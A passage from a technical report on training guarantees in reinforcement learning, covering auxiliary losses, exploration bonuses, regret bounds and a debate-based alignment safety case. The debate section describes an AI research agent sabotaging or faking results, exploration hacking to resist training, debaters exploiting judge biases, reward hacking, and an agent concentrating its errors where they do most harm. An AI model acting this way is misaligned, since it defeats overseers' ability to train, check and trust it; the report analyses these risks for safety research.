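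Another option is to train directly towards the filtered model. An ordinary reverse KL penalty can't do this, because it is infinite for any policy that gives a wrong answer with even a tiny probability. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a family of divergences that runs from forward to reverse KL, and reports the best coverage of all the methods it compares when the setting is close to the forward end. But forward KL can leave accuracy low. In Dymetman's small model, the restricted policy that best matched the filtered model in forward KL gave correct sequences only 39 per cent of the time, barely more than the base model's 35 per cent.

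None of these targets accounts for safety. In the coding example that starts with 1 per cent cheating, an even split between the two routes would raise cheating to 50 per cent, while the filtered model would keep it near 1 per cent. Sinha and colleagues warn that greater diversity can preserve undesirable behaviour if the reward does not penalise it.

Human examples could provide a more informed way to choose among policies that earn the same reward. The training objective in *Right in the Right Way* (2026) is the model's pass rate multiplied by a measure of how closely its correct answers resemble human demonstrations. This objective would favour genuine fixes if the human programmers had fixed their bugs properly. But it compares only certain features of the answers, so a cheating solution that matched the demonstrations on those features would still tie with an honest one.

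## Auxiliary losses and bonuses that fade to zero

A network's *features* are the quantities it computes from its input and bases its outputs on. Different features can support equally good outputs, just as different policies can earn the same reward. Developers often influence these features with an *auxiliary loss*, an extra training objective such as predicting the next camera image. Where rewards are rare, they also add a bonus for exploring. Either addition can provably leave the optimum of the main objective unchanged and still greatly affect what an agent learns in the time available.

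### When an extra loss is harmless

Suppose a network minimises L_main + λL_aux, where λ is the weight of the auxiliary loss. The auxiliary loss is harmless at the optimum if some parameters minimise both losses. Every minimum of the sum then also minimises the main loss, whatever the value of λ, because a higher main loss would have to be offset by an auxiliary loss below its minimum. The auxiliary loss is also harmless at the optimum if λ falls to zero during training, because only the main loss then remains.

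Neither condition determines the features. In the first case, the main loss may leave some features unconstrained, and the auxiliary loss then determines what they encode. In the second, training on the main loss alone starts from the features the auxiliary loss produced.

A very small network shows both effects. Its input is two independent numbers, x₁ and x₂, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The main task is to output x₁, which corresponds to the direction (1, 0), and the auxiliary task is to output x₂, or (0, 1). The network has a single feature, x₁ cos θ + x₂ sin θ, and each task multiplies it by its own coefficient. With the best coefficients, the mean squared error is sin²θ on the main task and cos²θ on the auxiliary task, so the total loss is

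sin²θ + λ cos²θ = λ + (1 − λ) sin²θ.

For λ below 1, the minimum is at θ = 0, where the feature is x₁ and the main error is zero. For λ above 1, it is at θ = 90°, where the feature is x₂ and the network does no better on the main task than one that always outputs zero. At λ = 1, every θ gives the minimum.

An auxiliary loss with λ = 0.9 is therefore harmless at the optimum, even though this network cannot satisfy both tasks. But it makes learning much slower. If the coefficients adjust instantly and θ follows the gradient, tan θ is proportional to exp(−2(1 − λ)t). The table starts from θ = 80°, where the main error is 0.97.

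| λ | Main error at the optimum | Main error at time 2 | Time until the main error is 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.94 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 0.97 | 202 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.00 | never |

Fading the weight to zero causes a similar delay. tan θ grows exactly as fast at λ = 2 as it later shrinks at λ = 0, so each unit of time at λ = 2 takes another unit at λ = 0 to undo.

The sharp threshold at λ = 1 exists only because the two targets are perpendicular. If the auxiliary target instead lies halfway between the original two, in the direction (1, 1), any positive λ turns the best feature away from x₁. At λ = 0.5, the main error at the optimum is then about 5 per cent.

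With two features the conflict disappears, because the network can represent both x₁ and x₂, so both errors are zero at the optimum for every λ. The main task needs only x₁, so without the auxiliary loss the second feature could be anything, including a copy of the first. The main error does not show whether the network has learned x₂, which may matter if a later task depends on x₂.

### How features change during training

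Early theoretical work on auxiliary losses in reinforcement learning studied *temporal-difference (TD) learning*, which updates each value estimate using the next one, as Q-learning and Sarsa do. *Monte Carlo* learning moves each estimate towards the complete returns that followed. *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics* (Lyle and Rowland, 2021) points out that for a fixed policy the two methods reach the same values by different paths.

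In a two-state example with γ = 0.9, the agent stays put with probability 0.9 and switches with probability 0.1. The first state's value estimate starts 1 too high, and the second's starts correct. Monte Carlo learning shrinks the first error and leaves the second at zero. Under TD learning, the average of the two errors shrinks at a rate of 0.1 and the difference between them at 0.28, so at time 10 the errors are 0.21 and 0.15. The second estimate becomes wrong because the two states are connected, and TD learning uses the first state's estimate to update the second's.

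Lyle and Rowland prove that many auxiliary predictions can build this kind of structure into a network's features. Without reward, training many predictions of the same value function shrinks the features towards zero, whereas predicting values for randomly generated rewards keeps them from collapsing. The proof assumes infinitely many predictions and fixed output weights. When they let the weights vary in a small gridworld, one feature first resembled a smooth pattern across the rooms and later a jagged one, so an agent's final features can depend on when training stops. On Atari games, predicting random rewards helped most noticeably in Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are very rare.

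Two popular auxiliary losses make the network predict what comes next. *Reconstruction* predicts the next observation, and *self-prediction* predicts the network's own features for that observation. Voelcker, Kastner and colleagues (2024), in *When does Self-Prediction help?*, analysed both in linear networks with a fixed policy. They assume the network has at least one feature for each of the environment's characteristic patterns of change that the reward depends on. Under this assumption, TD learning with self-prediction still has a solution with zero value error. Adding reconstruction can eliminate any such solution, because it makes the features represent the patterns that explain most of the next observation, and the reward may depend on other patterns. The network with one feature and two targets has a similar problem.

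Reconstruction did less harm in practice than this suggests. Voelcker and colleagues trained deep Q-networks on five small Atari-like games, with 30 runs per method, and neither auxiliary loss did worse than training without one. Self-prediction worked better than reconstruction in three of the five games. When they added irrelevant moving images from another game to the input, self-prediction had no clear advantage, and in several cases most of the methods failed to learn.

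Self-prediction also shows that learning dynamics can prevent a bad outcome that the optimum allows. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2023) note in *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning* that a network can minimise the loss perfectly by computing the same features for every input, because constant features are always predictable. In the linear model, features that start out distinct stay distinct if the part of the network that predicts them learns much faster than they do. A proof about the minimum of this loss would therefore make training look worse than it is.

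Later tests in deep agents have given mixed results. *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025) finds self-prediction crucial in some environments and harmful in others, and suggests that it helps a critic retain information when the reward is uninformative. *Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control* (2026) puts an extra layer between the shared features and the self-prediction loss so that the loss constrains the features less.

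An auxiliary loss can also help when the main objective favours the wrong features. *Latent action models* are meant to infer from video what action occurred between two frames. *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors* (2025) explains that training them to reconstruct the next frame pushes them to encode every changing pixel, including background movement unrelated to the action. *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?* (2025) shows in a linear model that an auxiliary loss for predicting the true action can keep this noise out. Labels for 1 per cent of the data were enough in its experiment.

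### Exploration bonuses that the agent pays back

An exploration bonus rewards an agent for reaching unfamiliar states. A common version, random network distillation (RND), trains one network to imitate another whose weights are random and fixed, and gives a larger bonus where the imitation is poor, which tends to be in unfamiliar states. Exploration bonuses can change the optimal policy. In a well-known example, an agent keeps watching a screen of flashing random images because they never become predictable.

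Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, convert almost any bonus into a form that preserves the optimal policies. The agent receives its bonuses F₀, F₁, … as usual until the last step of the episode, when it pays them all back with interest. With N steps, the final payment is

−Σ Fₙ / γᴺ⁻¹⁻ⁿ, with n running from 0 to N − 2.

When discounted to the start of the episode, the bonuses and the deduction cancel exactly. At any later step, future bonuses and their deduction also cancel, which leaves only the deduction for earlier bonuses. The current action cannot change that remaining deduction, so the deduction cannot affect which action is best. The proof requires that episodes end and that no bonus depends on the agent's later actions.

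Forbes and colleagues tested the method in DoorKey, an 8×8 gridworld where the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Each time the agent visited a place, it earned a bonus of α divided by the number of visits to that place so far in the episode. They also tested a variant that first subtracts the average bonus from every step, much like the constant shift that Müller and Kudenko applied to potentials. The table gives the training steps until the agent reliably reached the goal, with the average episode length afterwards in brackets.

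| Bonus | α = 0.005, γ = 0.99 | α = 0.02, γ = 0.995 | α = 0.025, γ = 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2.95 million (35.9) | never | never |
| ordinary | 1.46 million (37.3) | 2.88 million (60.5) | 6.07 million (62.0) |
| repaid | 2.29 million (37.1) | never | never |
| repaid, average subtracted | 1.67 million (36.4) | 1.67 million (51.8) | 1.26 million (51.2) |

The last two rows have the same guarantee, yet in two of the three settings one agent solved the task and the other never did. Forbes and colleagues attribute this to false associations early in training. Without the subtraction, nearly every step earns a small positive bonus and the last step brings a large loss, so the agent learns that the places where episodes end are bad. In DoorKey, the goal is one of them. The theorem implies that an agent that converges will eventually unlearn this, but these agents did not do so in the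 time they had. (The reported spread is across 16 parallel processes, not separate training runs, so it is hard to say how often either variant would fail.)

The bonus also helps only because the agent has not yet learned the full consequences of its actions. Forbes and colleagues put the repayment at the end of the episode partly so that agents would be slow to discover that the bonuses are worthless overall. In the easiest setting, agents learned faster with the ordinary bonus than with the repaid one, and Forbes and colleagues suggest that the agent with the repaid bonus may have discovered too soon that it was worthless.

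A more basic problem is that the final adjustment grows rapidly with episode length. With γ = 0.99 and a constant bonus c, it is about 170 times c after 100 steps and 2.3 million times c after 1,000. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested the method with an RND bonus in Montezuma's Revenge, whose episodes can be very long. In a single run of each variant, the agent earned no game reward.

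*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) presents a more general method that can subtract the bonus earlier. Of the delays tested in Montezuma's Revenge, one step worked best, but over ten runs the agents still scored lower than agents with an ordinary RND bonus. This is not very surprising, since a bonus subtracted on the next step gives the agent little reason to explore.

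### Bonuses that fade during training

The other way to protect the optimum is to reduce the bonus to zero before training ends. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) introduced PIES, which gives advice a weight that decays to zero. In its tests, the agent found the optimal policy even with bad advice. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues for bonuses that fade on their own as the agent learns about its environment, because a persistent bonus may bias the final policy.

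A bonus that fades to zero can still leave an agent with a worse policy than it started with, as in the two-armed bandit from the start of the report. With exact gradients, the probability of choosing the better arm depends only on the reward gap added up over time. Suppose the agent starts at 50 per cent and the worse arm carries a bonus of 3 that fades steadily to zero over 108 units of time. The bonus adds up to 162 and the true gap of 1 adds up to 108, a net of 54 in favour of the worse arm. When the bonus reaches zero, the agent therefore picks the better arm only 1 per cent of the time, and it needs another 54 units of time to get back to 50 per cent.

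In Montezuma's Revenge, Forbes, Wang and colleagues reduced the RND bonus steadily until it reached zero halfway through training, and repeated this 20 times. The agents did well at first, but their score fell rapidly as the halfway point approached and never recovered. They did not retain what they had learned under the bonus, even though they spent the second half of training on exactly the reward that the score measured. Forbes, Wang and colleagues conclude that the schedule could either preserve the optimal policy or make good use of the bonus, but that doing both was difficult.

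They do not isolate the cause, but one plausible explanation is that without a bonus the agents met too few rewards to maintain what they had learned. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) reports a severe case of this shortage in a task with a small penalty for every step. None of its agents without a bonus reached the goal in 20 million steps, while those with a bonus reached it within the first few thousand. One of the bonuses was only about 0.3 times the size of the penalty, so it cannot have worked simply by making the net reward for each step positive.

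Forbes, Wang and colleagues therefore propose keeping the bonus and correcting it. If the critic rates an action below the current policy's average on the game reward, their method lowers the bonus just enough to keep the action below average overall. If the action is average or better, the method raises the bonus where necessary to keep it at or above average overall. The proof assumes accurate value estimates, which a new critic does not produce. The best version phased in the correction and scored higher than the ordinary bonus (p = 0.038). It began training the same way as the fading schedule but kept its gains.

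Researchers also use such bonuses when training language models. *Exploratory Memory-Augmented LLM Agent via Hybrid On- and Off-Policy Optimization* (2026) trained an agent on a simulated chemistry task. Halving the bonus, doubling it or replacing it with RND affected the speed and stability of learning but led to similar final scores. Without the bonus, scores leveled off lower. *CDE* (2025) trained a model using GRPO and a bonus that depends on how improbable a response is under the model that generated it. It compared a constant bonus with three fading schedules, and calls the decay crucial.

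*CDE* also reports that early in ordinary GRPO training, the model was more confident in its correct responses than in its wrong ones, but this difference gradually vanished. With the bonus, the difference lasted throughout training. A user who relies on the model's confidence to spot mistakes would therefore be better off with the model trained with the bonus, even if both were equally accurate.

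### Different behaviour at equal scores

Most of these studies compare scores, which makes it hard to tell whether a bonus or an auxiliary loss leaves lasting habits. In Montezuma's Revenge, for example, agents trained with an RND bonus tend to seek out danger, which researchers call "dancing with skulls". The experiment with the fading bonus measured only game score, so it does not show whether the agents still did this after the bonus reached zero.

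The DoorKey results hint that a bonus can affect how long agents take to reach the goal even when their scores barely differ. The task gives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal however long it takes, so all the agents that solved it had practically the same undiscounted score. In the setting with the largest bonus, those trained with the ordinary bonus took 62 steps on average and those trained with the corrected bonus took 51. In the setting with the smallest bonus, agents trained with the corrected bonus still took slightly longer than those trained with no bonus, 36.4 steps against 35.9.

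Tests on unfamiliar tasks can reveal larger differences. Lawson, Hugessen and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning*, trained agents to imitate recorded behaviour. Such agents can do well on the routes in their data and still fail when they must join parts of two routes to reach a new goal. A self-prediction loss for predicting features one step ahead helped only a little, but a version for predicting them at randomly chosen distances into the future did better on average than all the other methods compared.

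*When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) comes closest to a test at equal score. The agent and a random process take turns, in random order, writing the digits of a binary number, and the agent earns a reward if the final number is divisible by 5. To play well, it has to keep track of the remainder. One step in ten reveals the remainder, hidden among random symbols, and the auxiliary loss trains the network to predict this extra signal. On episodes of up to 32 digits, agents scored 0.93 of the best possible result with the auxiliary loss and 0.90 without it. On episodes of 65 to 128 digits, longer than any in training, they scored 0.80 with it and 0.61 without it. A simple classifier could also recover the remainder more accurately from the features of networks trained with the auxiliary loss.

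These are averages over five runs on one task, and the scores on long episodes varied a good deal with the auxiliary loss. In the same study, a loss for predicting the digit written at the current step brought no benefit on two simpler tasks and sometimes lowered the reward. Allchin also found that, across nine tasks where agents fell well short of the best possible result, some networks had hardly learned the hidden state, while others had learned it but still acted badly.

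## A debate safety case built on a training guarantee

Each guarantee discussed so far concerns one change to how an agent learns. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), written by four researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, bases an argument about a whole deployed system on a proof about training. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The paper offers only a sketch of one, which sets out what a developer would have to show and leaves some of the evidence blank.

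The system in the sketch is an AI agent that does AI research inside a company and could sabotage that research, for instance by faking results. It works in a datacentre with no outside connection. Developers send it a question, let it work for a fixed period such as 12 hours, receive something like a research paper, and reset the datacentre.

### How debate is meant to reward honesty

In AI debate, one model (Alice) answers a question and a second (Bob) attacks it. A judge decides who won, and reinforcement learning rewards the winner. The judge may be unable to check the whole answer, so the debaters narrow the dispute step by step to a small claim the judge can check. Proponents hope lies will be harder to defend than the truth.

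Experiments with human debaters showed that a dishonest debater could win with a long, plausible argument containing a flaw that neither side could find. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that the number has factors, but finding them is infeasible. Alice, the dishonest debater, can claim that it has none, split the possible factors into ranges, and claim that each range is empty. Her opponent, Bob, knows that one of these claims is false but can't tell which.

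In their protocol, Bob gives probabilities instead. Suppose Alice's answer depends on ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob can say that exactly one is false and that each is true with probability 0.9, which is enough to reject Alice's answer. Alice may then challenge any of his ten estimates, but the subclaim she picks will be true nine times in ten, as Bob predicted, so on average she gains nothing.

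The protocol works only for arguments that aren't too sensitive to errors in their subclaims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument *ρ-stable* if the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε when each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε. If a drug counts as effective when most studies support it, and two thirds do, ρ is 4. If 50 of 99 studies support it, an error in one of those 50 can reverse the conclusion, and ρ is 50. Alice may lose with a true argument that is too sensitive to such errors, which makes the system less useful but not less safe.

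### From the equilibrium to the deployed agent

The safety case has four main claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium of the game, where neither could gain much by switching to another policy.
2. Near any such equilibrium, the agent's answers are wrong at most a small fraction of the time.
3. In deployment, the error rate stays below a slightly higher limit because training continues.
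4. At that error rate, the agent can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

Buhl and colleagues call this type of argument an *asymptotic guarantee*, meaning that "high performance during training implies (approximate) alignment". The definition doesn't mention training time, although the name suggests unlimited training. The debate guarantee covers a policy that already scores well, however it got there, whereas a convergence guarantee, like the one for the two-armed bandit, describes where a learner ends up if it trains forever. The debate guarantee can therefore apply to an agent after finite training, but the developer has to show that this agent scores well enough, and then that it behaves the same way in use.

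A UK AISI research agenda published the same month defines the term slightly differently, as a proof that a process with "enough resources", including training time, meets a specification. It also calls for separate evidence that training converges. *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (Pfau, 2025) presents combining the proof with this evidence as a middle way between testing alone, which can't cover every case in advance, and a full proof about the model, which seems too hard.

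### How close is close enough

The gap identity for KL-penalised fine-tuning gave a useful conclusion about the policy only when the score was extremely close to the optimum, and debate has the same problem. The theorem by Brown-Cohen and colleagues concerns an equilibrium in which Alice commits to a policy and Bob responds to it. If neither player can gain as much as ε/ρ^(d+1) by switching, where d is the depth of the debate, Alice answers more than 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly. The theorem also assumes that, on all but a fraction ε/ρ^(d+1) of the questions, Alice can answer every subclaim and her arguments are stable.

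An error rate of 0.1 per cent requires ε = 0.0002. The table shows what this means for ρ = 4. Its last column assumes that the payoff varies between debates with a standard deviation of 0.01, which is modest given that Alice can gain or lose up to 1 in the final round alone.

| Depth | Payoff of an honest Alice | Permitted gain from switching | Debates needed to detect 0.1% wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
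| 1 | 0.06 | 0.00001 | 26,000 |
| 3 | 0.004 | 0.0000008 | 6.6 million |
| 5 | 0.0002 | 0.00000005 | 1.7 billion |

Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that developers can tell from Alice's average payoff whether training has succeeded. This is an advantage over KL-penalised fine-tuning, where the value of the optimum is usually unknown. But if Alice answers one question in a thousand wrongly against a strong Bob, her average payoff falls by only a thousandth of an already small amount, so the signal is very faint in deep debates. A real agent may be accurate even when it is further from equilibrium than the proof allows.

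The sketch relied on this theorem before the theorem was public. An earlier preprint of the proof defined stability incorrectly, and a July 2026 version corrects the error.

The evidence that training would reach such an equilibrium is weak. Buhl and colleagues suggest checking that further training brings diminishing returns and that the outputs look reasonable. They also note that algorithms can solve such games efficiently when a table lists every strategy, which is not the case for neural networks. Diminishing returns are a poor test on their own, because the bandit learners of Mei and colleagues and of Lin and colleagues levelled off below the optimum. Buhl and colleagues list getting stuck as a possible failure and say they have no good evidence against it.

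Theory about learning in debate is also thin. According to *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026), the two closest earlier studies treat debate as a repeated game with fixed payoffs. This lets them use classic results showing that the players' average play converges to an equilibrium, but they assume that the equilibrium answer is correct. Convergence on average also doesn't guarantee that the last policy, which is the one a developer deploys, is close to equilibrium. In a game where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, two learners can keep switching between heads and tails forever while their averages settle at the equilibrium of playing heads half the time.

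A newer protocol, from *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), may be easier to train. Bob either shows that Alice's argument is too delicate, in which case she loses, or randomly picks a subclaim for further debate, using carefully chosen probabilities. Playing honestly is then a good strategy for each debater whatever the other does, so Bob doesn't have to adapt to Alice's particular way of cheating. Li, Xun and colleagues say that equilibria of this kind are much more stable and tractable to train towards, though their own results are proofs, not training runs.

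### Whether the agent has tried enough

Even a stable score doesn't show that the agent has found its best strategies. Buhl and colleagues worry most about *exploration hacking*, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training won't reinforce them. For example, a debater might never use a good counterargument, to keep people from learning about it. They therefore require an *exploration guarantee*, evidence that untried strategies wouldn't earn the model much more reward.

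An advantage of this requirement is that nobody has to define scheming or determine the model's intentions. It also covers ordinary, unintentional failures to explore, such as that of the bandit learner that hardly ever tried its better arm. Buhl and colleagues expect exploration hacking to be the main obstacle to reaching the equilibrium, but call this "mostly a hunch" and leave the evidence blank. Much simpler learners often get stuck, so ordinary failures deserve at least as much attention.

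The sketch describes several ways to look for missed reward. Developers could compare the model with the best of many attempts by a trusted model, train another model to predict the gains from further exploration, or examine the network's internals. They could also freeze one debater, Alice, and keep training the other, Bob. If Alice's reward then hardly falls, that is some evidence that she was not holding back. However, both debaters come from the same training process, so Bob might also avoid certain arguments, which would make the result look better than it should.

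None of these methods yet provides a guarantee. Pfau said in April 2025 that researchers were "pretty far" from training algorithms with suitable guarantees. UK AISI's agenda called for experiments on models that deliberately explore too little. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck et al., 2026) has since shown that models can learn to resist reinforcement learning this way, and that current frontier models sometimes reason about doing so when they know enough about their training.

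### Whether the game rewards correct answers

If the debaters do reach an equilibrium, the proof shows only that debate gives roughly the same verdicts as a process that would take far more work, in which the debaters spell out every argument and counterargument and judges rule on all of them. That process might still miss the truth. Some knowledge, such as a researcher's sense of which experiment is promising, may be hard to defend step by step. Alice might also give a term different meanings in different subclaims, and a judge who sees only one subclaim wouldn't notice.

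Judges' random mistakes should average out over training, but training can teach a debater to exploit their systematic ones. UK AISI identifies systematic human error as a weak point of the sketch and proposes changes to the protocol that would partly reduce it. According to *London Alignment Workshop 2026*, Konstantinos Voudouris of UK AISI reported there that debate can backfire when debaters exploit a judge's biases.

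The most direct evidence on trained debaters comes from Brown-Cohen and Kenton's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind paper that describes training on competition mathematics with a language model as the judge. When a single model learned from the judge's verdicts, its accuracy soon peaked and then fell, while the scores the judge gave it kept rising. With a second model as critic, accuracy rose to a higher level and stayed there. Debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap between the single model's peak accuracy and the accuracy of a model trained on the correct answers.

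This is encouraging, but it also shows that the debaters were far from an equilibrium that rewards only correct answers, or that their game had no such equilibrium. The critic tried to sway the judge with capital letters and talk of catastrophic flaws. Accuracy collapsed in preliminary runs that didn't limit the length of the critic's visible output, but the limit may also keep the critic from explaining subtle flaws. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found that on programming and logic tasks, debate improved the reward only when the critic was better at recognising correct answers than the judge alone. They warn against assuming that this result carries over to tasks without clear answers.

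Geoffrey Irving, who worked on both the sketch and the prover-estimator protocol, told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that there was no good solution to the problem of hidden flaws. He said nobody could yet prove, even in a toy model of a superintelligent system, that such supervision methods would work. He added that current models become less accurate after a few turns of argument, so experiments on them don't yet test the long debates that the theory is about.

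Correct answers don't rule out every kind of harm either. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that a debater can be honest and follow the rules but still disclose information it shouldn't.

### Training that continues after deployment

A deployed agent will meet questions that differ from its training questions, and it might behave well in training only because it recognises training. Buhl and colleagues respond by continuing to train the agent throughout deployment. Every answer and action goes through debate, and after every k steps the developers update the model using the same reward as before deployment.

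How well this works depends on the delay. Suppose the developers update the agent every 1,000 answers, and a change in the questions raises its error rate from 0.1 to 5 per cent. The agent will then give about 50 wrong answers before the first update, and more if one update isn't enough. The formal version of the argument is a regret bound, which limits the total loss over time.

The evidence for this premise would be mostly practical. The developer would have to show that updates are frequent enough, that they reach every copy of the model, and that the agent can't switch them off. Since the deployment is hypothetical, no such evidence exists yet. Continued training also changes the policy the earlier evidence described. Buhl and colleagues note that continued training could make the agent more capable and give it new ways to do harm. The developer would presumably have to keep checking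 exploration as well.

### A thousand wrong answers

An error rate of 0.1 per cent means 1,000 wrong answers in a million. If each wastes £20 of a researcher's time, the total cost is £20,000, which a large company could easily accept. But the low error rate does little to reassure if even one of those answers can cause irreversible harm.

It also matters which answers are wrong. Suppose that 100 of the million questions give the agent a chance to do irreversible harm. If errors fall at random, the chance that at least one of those 100 answers is wrong is about 10 per cent. An agent that chose its errors could get all 100 wrong and still have 900 of its allowed errors left. UK AISI's agenda warns that an advanced model might control its failures, which learning theory normally treats as random.

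The sketch therefore covers only *low-stakes* settings, where a few bad decisions can do only a little damage. In a *high-stakes* setting, a single bad decision could be catastrophic. To show that the datacentre is low-stakes, Buhl and colleagues assume every error is as harmful as the agent can make it and ask how many bad actions sabotage would take.

Suppose a run involves 10,000 actions and sabotage requires 30 bad ones. At an error rate of 0.1 per cent, a run contains 10 errors on average. If errors are independent, only about one run in 4 million reaches 30. But an agent that behaved perfectly in 99 runs could take 1,000 bad actions in the hundredth and still have an average error rate of 0.1 per cent. The limit on errors must therefore hold within each run, and continued training can enforce it only against errors that debate catches.

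The protocol of Li, Xun and colleagues would help here, because its guarantee applies to each question instead of to an average. If Alice's claim is false, a single debate of depth 5 with ρ = 4 guarantees Bob only a 1 in 1,024 chance of exposing it, so catching her with 99.9 per cent probability could take about 7,100 debates. With 99 subclaims at each level, checking everything would take 9.5 billion judgements. Li, Xun and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better without further assumptions about human judgement.

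As a final check, Buhl and colleagues require the agent's paper to pass several separate debates before anyone uses it. If each debate independently missed a false paper one time in ten, only one false paper in 100,000 would pass all five of five debates. But five debates would be no better than one if they all missed the same papers. At the 2026 workshop, Aleksandr Bowkis of UK AISI warned that AI research agents can produce plausible but wrong work that neither people nor other agents easily detect, and that correlated errors make this worse.

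Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that the low-stakes assumption probably won't hold for the most dangerous systems. They suggest that developers could debate several candidate actions before the agent carries one out, or search for situations in which the model would misbehave. They are far from confident that either would be enough.

### Objections from safety engineering

Safety cases come from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and specialists from that tradition have criticised how AI researchers use them. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) address the AI literature in general, not the debate sketch. They mainly object that this literature concentrates on the decision to deploy. They argue that an aircraft is safe because engineers reduced its risks throughout its design, not because it didn't crash in tests. Without a record of each hazard and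 what the developer did about it, a safety case can become "paper safety", a document that only confirms a decision already made.

This criticism applies only partly to the debate sketch, because its main evidence concerns how developers train the agent and its checks continue after deployment. But the sketch starts from a pre-trained model and doesn't cover whether different data or a different design would have made sabotage less likely.

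Feakins and colleagues also raise the problem of extreme harm. Engineers usually rate a risk by combining its probability with its severity. If the harm is human extinction, the severity seems infinite, and even a negligible probability gives an infinite risk. British safety regulation offers a way to avoid this problem with the principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". A developer must keep reducing a risk until the cost of further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Under this principle, a developer couldn't just show that the error rate is below a stated limit if running a few more debates per answer could easily lower it.

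Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone could make a strong case of this kind with current techniques. They recommend adding independent evidence, such as tests of the agent's behaviour and studies of its internal workings, so that the case doesn't depend on a single argument.

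## Guarantees that hold after finitely many steps

A proof about the limit of training does not establish how an agent behaves before reaching that limit. *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, makes this point about an agent that learns what people value by observing them. Even if its designers got nearly everything right, so that the agent knew what counts as evidence about human values, some sequence of observations would convince it that everyone would be better off dead. Cosmic rays could produce that sequence by flipping bits in the computer's memory. The chance is tiny but not zero, so no proof can show that the agent is safe for its whole lifetime with probability 1. In the long run, cosmic rays flip only a tiny share of the bits, which a competent learner can allow for, so the agent is presumably still safe in the limit.

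The post's author is willing to accept the risk from cosmic rays. But more ordinary errors in the data could mislead an agent in the same way, and later evidence can't undo an irreversible act. The author asks whether designers can aim for anything stronger than safety in the limit, and some replies suggest they can. One proposes bounding the probability that the agent is still far from optimal at a given time. Another points to *delegative reinforcement learning*, in which the agent leaves risky choices to an adviser.

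For some learners, convergence itself is dangerous. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) studies agents that become optimal in the limit in every environment a computer could simulate. Such an agent has to keep checking whether some neglected course of action is better. Assuming that the environment never offers near-maximal reward forever, then for any given event, including its own destruction, the agent eventually either causes it or loses the ability to cause it. The definition of optimality allows this because it compares the agent only with the best it could still do from its current position, so an agent stuck in a trap where nothing it does makes any difference counts as optimal.

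### What a regret bound permits

*Regret* is the total reward that the best policy would have earned over some period, minus what the learner earned. Suppose a theorem limits regret to 10√T after T steps. At a million steps the limit is 10,000, or an average loss of at most 0.01 per step. If each unsafe act adds 1 to regret, the learner could still commit 10,000 of them without exceeding the limit.

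The bound also doesn't limit when unsafe acts happen. A learner that behaved perfectly for the first million steps could commit about 14,000 unsafe acts in the second million. The average loss per step keeps falling, and after 10¹⁴ steps it is at most one in a million, but by then the bound allows 100 million unsafe acts. Assigning a larger loss to each unsafe act doesn't help much, because such bounds normally grow in proportion to the largest possible loss per step. If the loss for an unsafe act is 10,000 instead of 1, the bound becomes 100,000√T, which still allows 10,000 unsafe acts in a million steps.

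Sample-complexity bounds, often called PAC bounds (for "probably approximately correct"), limit the number of episodes in which the policy's expected return is more than ε below the best possible. They hold with probability at least 1 − δ. Suppose ε is 0.01 and an agent commits one unsafe act in every 200 episodes, where each act lowers the return by 1. Its expected loss is 0.005 per episode, which is less than ε, so it could commit 5,000 unsafe acts per million episodes forever without any episode counting toward the limit.

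Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017), in *Unifying PAC and Regret*, prove that PAC and regret guarantees can conflict. Even on two-armed bandits, no learner can have both average expected regret that falls to zero on every problem and a finite limit on its mistakes for small ε. Low expected regret requires trying each arm repeatedly, in case it is better than it looks. If the worse arm is an unsafe act, the learner has to keep committing it, though less and less often.

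"Unifying PAC and Regret: Uniform PAC Bounds for Episodic Reinforcement Learning" proposes Uniform-PAC, a stronger standard than PAC that limits the number of mistakes of every size at once and implies convergence to an optimal policy with high probability. The paper's algorithm meets this standard, but its bound is large. For a task with ten states, four actions and ten steps per episode, the bound allows about 400 million episodes in which the policy's expected return is more than 0.1 below optimal, ignoring constants and logarithms. The algorithm may well learn much faster, but the bound doesn't guarantee it.

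### Leaving risky choices to an adviser

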